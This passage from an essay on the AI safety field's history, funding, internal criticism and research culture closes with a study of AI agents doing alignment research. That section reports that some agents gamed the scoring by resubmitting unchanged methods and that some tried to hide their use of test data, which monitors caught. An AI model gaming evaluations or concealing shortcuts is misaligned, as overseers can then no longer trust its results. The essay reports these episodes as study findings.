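The prizes grew much larger than any the Singularity Institute could have offered in 2011. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. Then Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Nick Beckstead, who had by then left the fund, wrote in an update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the prizes would very probably never be paid. He advised entrants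 to save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy.

Ahmed found most of her interviewees very earnest. For years she had also met people in effective altruist T-shirts who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to get out of teaching for a term and regarded it as an ordinary grant. The lack of disclosure troubled her more. She and her colleagues saw forum posts that advised people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism, and readers who don't know about that connection can't take it into account.

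Many young fields carry out the same four activities. Henry Manne's law and economics seminars also combined free teaching, friendly company and donors with a purpose, and some of what he taught was true. Fieldwork of this kind can explain why a belief spreads, but it can't establish whether the belief is correct. Ahmed also firmly believes that the speculative risks take policymakers' time away from problems with solutions they could test now. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she objected to philanthropists paying to place journalists in major newsrooms, because some of the journalists already share the safety community's assumptions when they arrive.

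### Two groups in the same conferences

Ahmed's complaint that present-day harms are neglected is common among researchers in AI ethics, who study discrimination, privacy and accountability in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller measured how separate this group is from safety researchers. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, had a language model remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. They mapped which authors had written together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same group.

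They also describe the few links between the groups as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest paths from one group to the other. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors at random, the top 1% still sat on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the fragility therefore seems to come from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have written with many others. Better evidence of a real divide is that 16.9% of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

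The 83.1% figure also makes the split look cleaner than it is, since just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists. But a single keyword was enough to put someone in this group, so it is easy to exaggerate the overlap too.

Silva and Oduro found that the two groups often publish in the same places but rely on different evidence. About 94% of safety papers use automated measurements, and only about 1% study people. Only 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this difference is partly a result of the definitions, which put most work on social bias under ethics. Their argument is stronger for harm caused by safety measures themselves. Researchers have found that filters for toxic language, and some alignment training,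 work badly for speakers of African American English. These techniques are failing people they are supposed to protect, but the papers about those failures are counted as ethics.

Safety researchers can reply that a group worried about extinction may leave discrimination to people who know more about it. Roytburg and Miller also mention the complaint that ethics researchers' recommendations are often too general for an engineer to carry out. Specialising is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the two groups so rarely write together about aims they share, such as seeing inside opaque systems and keeping people in charge of them. Roytburg and Miller suggest that interpretability tools could help with audits for bias, and that the methods ethicists use to consult the public could help decide which human values a machine should follow.

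### Money and disagreement

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the institutes. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre argued that the study of existential risk had built a disputed moral view into its methods. In their view, researchers who count any failure to reach a technologically advanced future as a catastrophe have already assumed what humanity is for, even if they think they are only estimating a risk. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to study extinction separately from that ideal future and to give the public more say in which risks to take. They also thought it unhealthy for so many scholars to depend on a few donors who held the same view. They wrote that they had lost collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish and whether funders would hold the paper against them and their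 institutes.

Avital Balwit, who later worked at the Future Fund, called the paper the best piece of criticism she had read and said she was very sorry about what its authors had gone through. Her response was generous but didn't change who paid for the research. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) describes a pattern in which people who pointed out a growing party line met with agreement and "a refusal to do much about it".

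Open Philanthropy did pay for some disagreement. Its contest drew 135 entries on the risks from transformative AI, and it separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, as a challenge to its own outlook. The institute was already due to receive $6.3 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for rewarding critics, though it still chose which ones to reward. Holden Karnofsky's career is better evidence that people in the field could listen to critics, since he once criticized the Singularity Institute and later ran the field's largest budget.

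### The charge of ideology

Émile Torres, who co-wrote one of the histories of existential risk studies, spent ten years in the movement and now regards it as dangerous. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL. In the interview with Hendrix, Torres accused the people who warn about superintelligence of also starting the race to build it, since DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of the same movement. Torres also said that when longtermists promise to prevent "human extinction", they count our technologically altered descendants as human, so our own species could disappear without this counting as extinction. By their definition, a future in which people stay much as they are might even count as an existential catastrophe.

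Much of the history supports the first accusation. The Singularity Institute began with a plan to build a superhuman AI by 2010, and the founders of DeepMind sat on the scientific committee of the Puerto Rico conference. It is much harder to say whether the race would have happened without the movement, because there was a lot of money to be made from deep learning. The second accusation is fair when applied to Bostrom's early papers, which treat humanity's permanent failure to develop as a catastrophe alongside extinction.

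Torres's criticism is much less fair to the field as a whole. The argument that a machine with the wrong goal might kill everyone doesn't depend on wanting to colonise the galaxy, and people who find that prospect repellent can still want to survive. Torres also said that even the most extreme pessimists want general AI as soon as possible, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Torres accepts that many employees of the AI companies don't share the vision or don't know about it.

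### Research outside the journals

Transformer took a friendlier tone in its report on insularity, which perhaps makes the report more worrying. It described a field whose researchers, funders and company contacts often live in the same two or three cities, share offices and date one another. Close friends can check each other's work quickly, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed it partly on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing methods their field already had. Transformer also cited a paper that compared studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what their chimpanzees did.

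The field's defenders reasonably argue that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, and one major conference had to condemn reviewers who handed their reviewing to ChatGPT. Universities could have taken up the subject earlier, but academics took little interest for most of the period when outsiders were setting up forums and fellowships. American federal agencies still have limited interest in alignment research.

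But speed was hardly among the reasons David Krueger listed in 2023 when he described why safety researchers outside universities told him they avoided academic venues. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason is what the critics complain about. One of Transformer's readers added that people who talk mainly to each other never learn to explain themselves to anyone else.

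The 1,282 conference papers of 2025 don't fit this picture well, because all of them were peer reviewed. The most likely explanation is that "AI safety" now covers two overlapping populations. One is large, mostly academic and seldom mentions catastrophe in print. The other is the much smaller community that Ahmed and Transformer describe, which talks about catastrophe constantly and does much of its talking online. Nobody has yet measured how many people belong to both.

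### A code for safety research

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed that the field adopt stricter rules of evidence than the rest of AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) starts from the difference between showing that a system can do something and showing that it never will. A program that answers 99.9% of questions correctly is excellent by ordinary standards, but if the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe, the failures matter more than the average. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie thinks the evidence required should grow with the harm a mistake would cause, but doesn't want to copy the aircraft figure because nobody has the data to calculate one for AI.

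The proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. It comes with a scoring system for conferences, funders and laboratories, and four levels of disclosure for results that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish in full. Following the code would make claims about safety easier for outsiders to check, but Navaie doesn't claim that it would make any AI system safe.

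Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five signs of rigour to see how common such habits already are. Nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack on its central claim. This last finding is less damning than it looks, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, and Navaie coded all ten papers alone, with no other field for comparison. A larger study with two coders is under way. The recommendation is good whatever that study finds, since a community accused of groupthink has more reason than most to let outsiders test its results. But the first laboratory to follow the code would publish more slowly than its rivals, so Navaie expects that conferences or funders would have to push everyone to adopt it at once.

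### Are more people still the main need?

In 2016 Karnofsky mainly wanted to get more technically able people thinking about AI risk, and most field-building since then has tried to supply them. *Now what*, a post on LessWrong, describes the logic as a pyramid scheme: someone who recruits two people like themselves has supposedly doubled their impact, but if everybody recruited, nobody would do the research. By 2026 machines had begun to do some of the research, which was a second reason to doubt the logic of recruiting.

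Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each fault, five of them worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result.
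2. A monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests and checked that it hadn't lost general ability. The agent then posted the result for the others to see.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

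(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would therefore score one half. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root. If a method brought no improvement on just one test, its overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on the easy tests alone.

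For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

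Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise anything, while the agents' top method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and probably benefited from luck. But luck can't explain why the leading methods also beat the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten faults. The monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others tried to hide their use of test data.

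All of this depended on good tests that people had already built. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided subjects such as scalable oversight, where no such test exists and a human judge might not notice an agent's mistake. These subjects matter most if a future system is cleverer than its overseers.

Somebody also has to decide which projects are worth doing, and models are still poor at that. In *TASTE*, published the same month, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton asked models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated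 the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Studies of AI research in general have found similar weaknesses. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by language models with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The models found the right subjects but rarely the concrete approaches, and expert reviewers thought the models' proposals fell furthest behind in their chances of success. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), the best model made the right choice in 59.7% of research and engineering decisions. Guessing would succeed only about a quarter of the time, because a model had to choose correctly twice, with the options in both orders.

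The field therefore probably no longer needs more recruits of the usual kind above all else. MATS already turns most applicants away, and agents can now do some of the work that a new researcher would have started on. The EA Crux Project also lists the field's main bottleneck as training that is aimed too heavily at producing researchers. The field has a greater shortage of people who can choose a problem, build a test that a clever system can't cheat, and recognise when a good score means nothing. People usually learn these skills through several years of the kind of small projects that agents can now finish in a weekend, and nobody has yet found another way to teach them.
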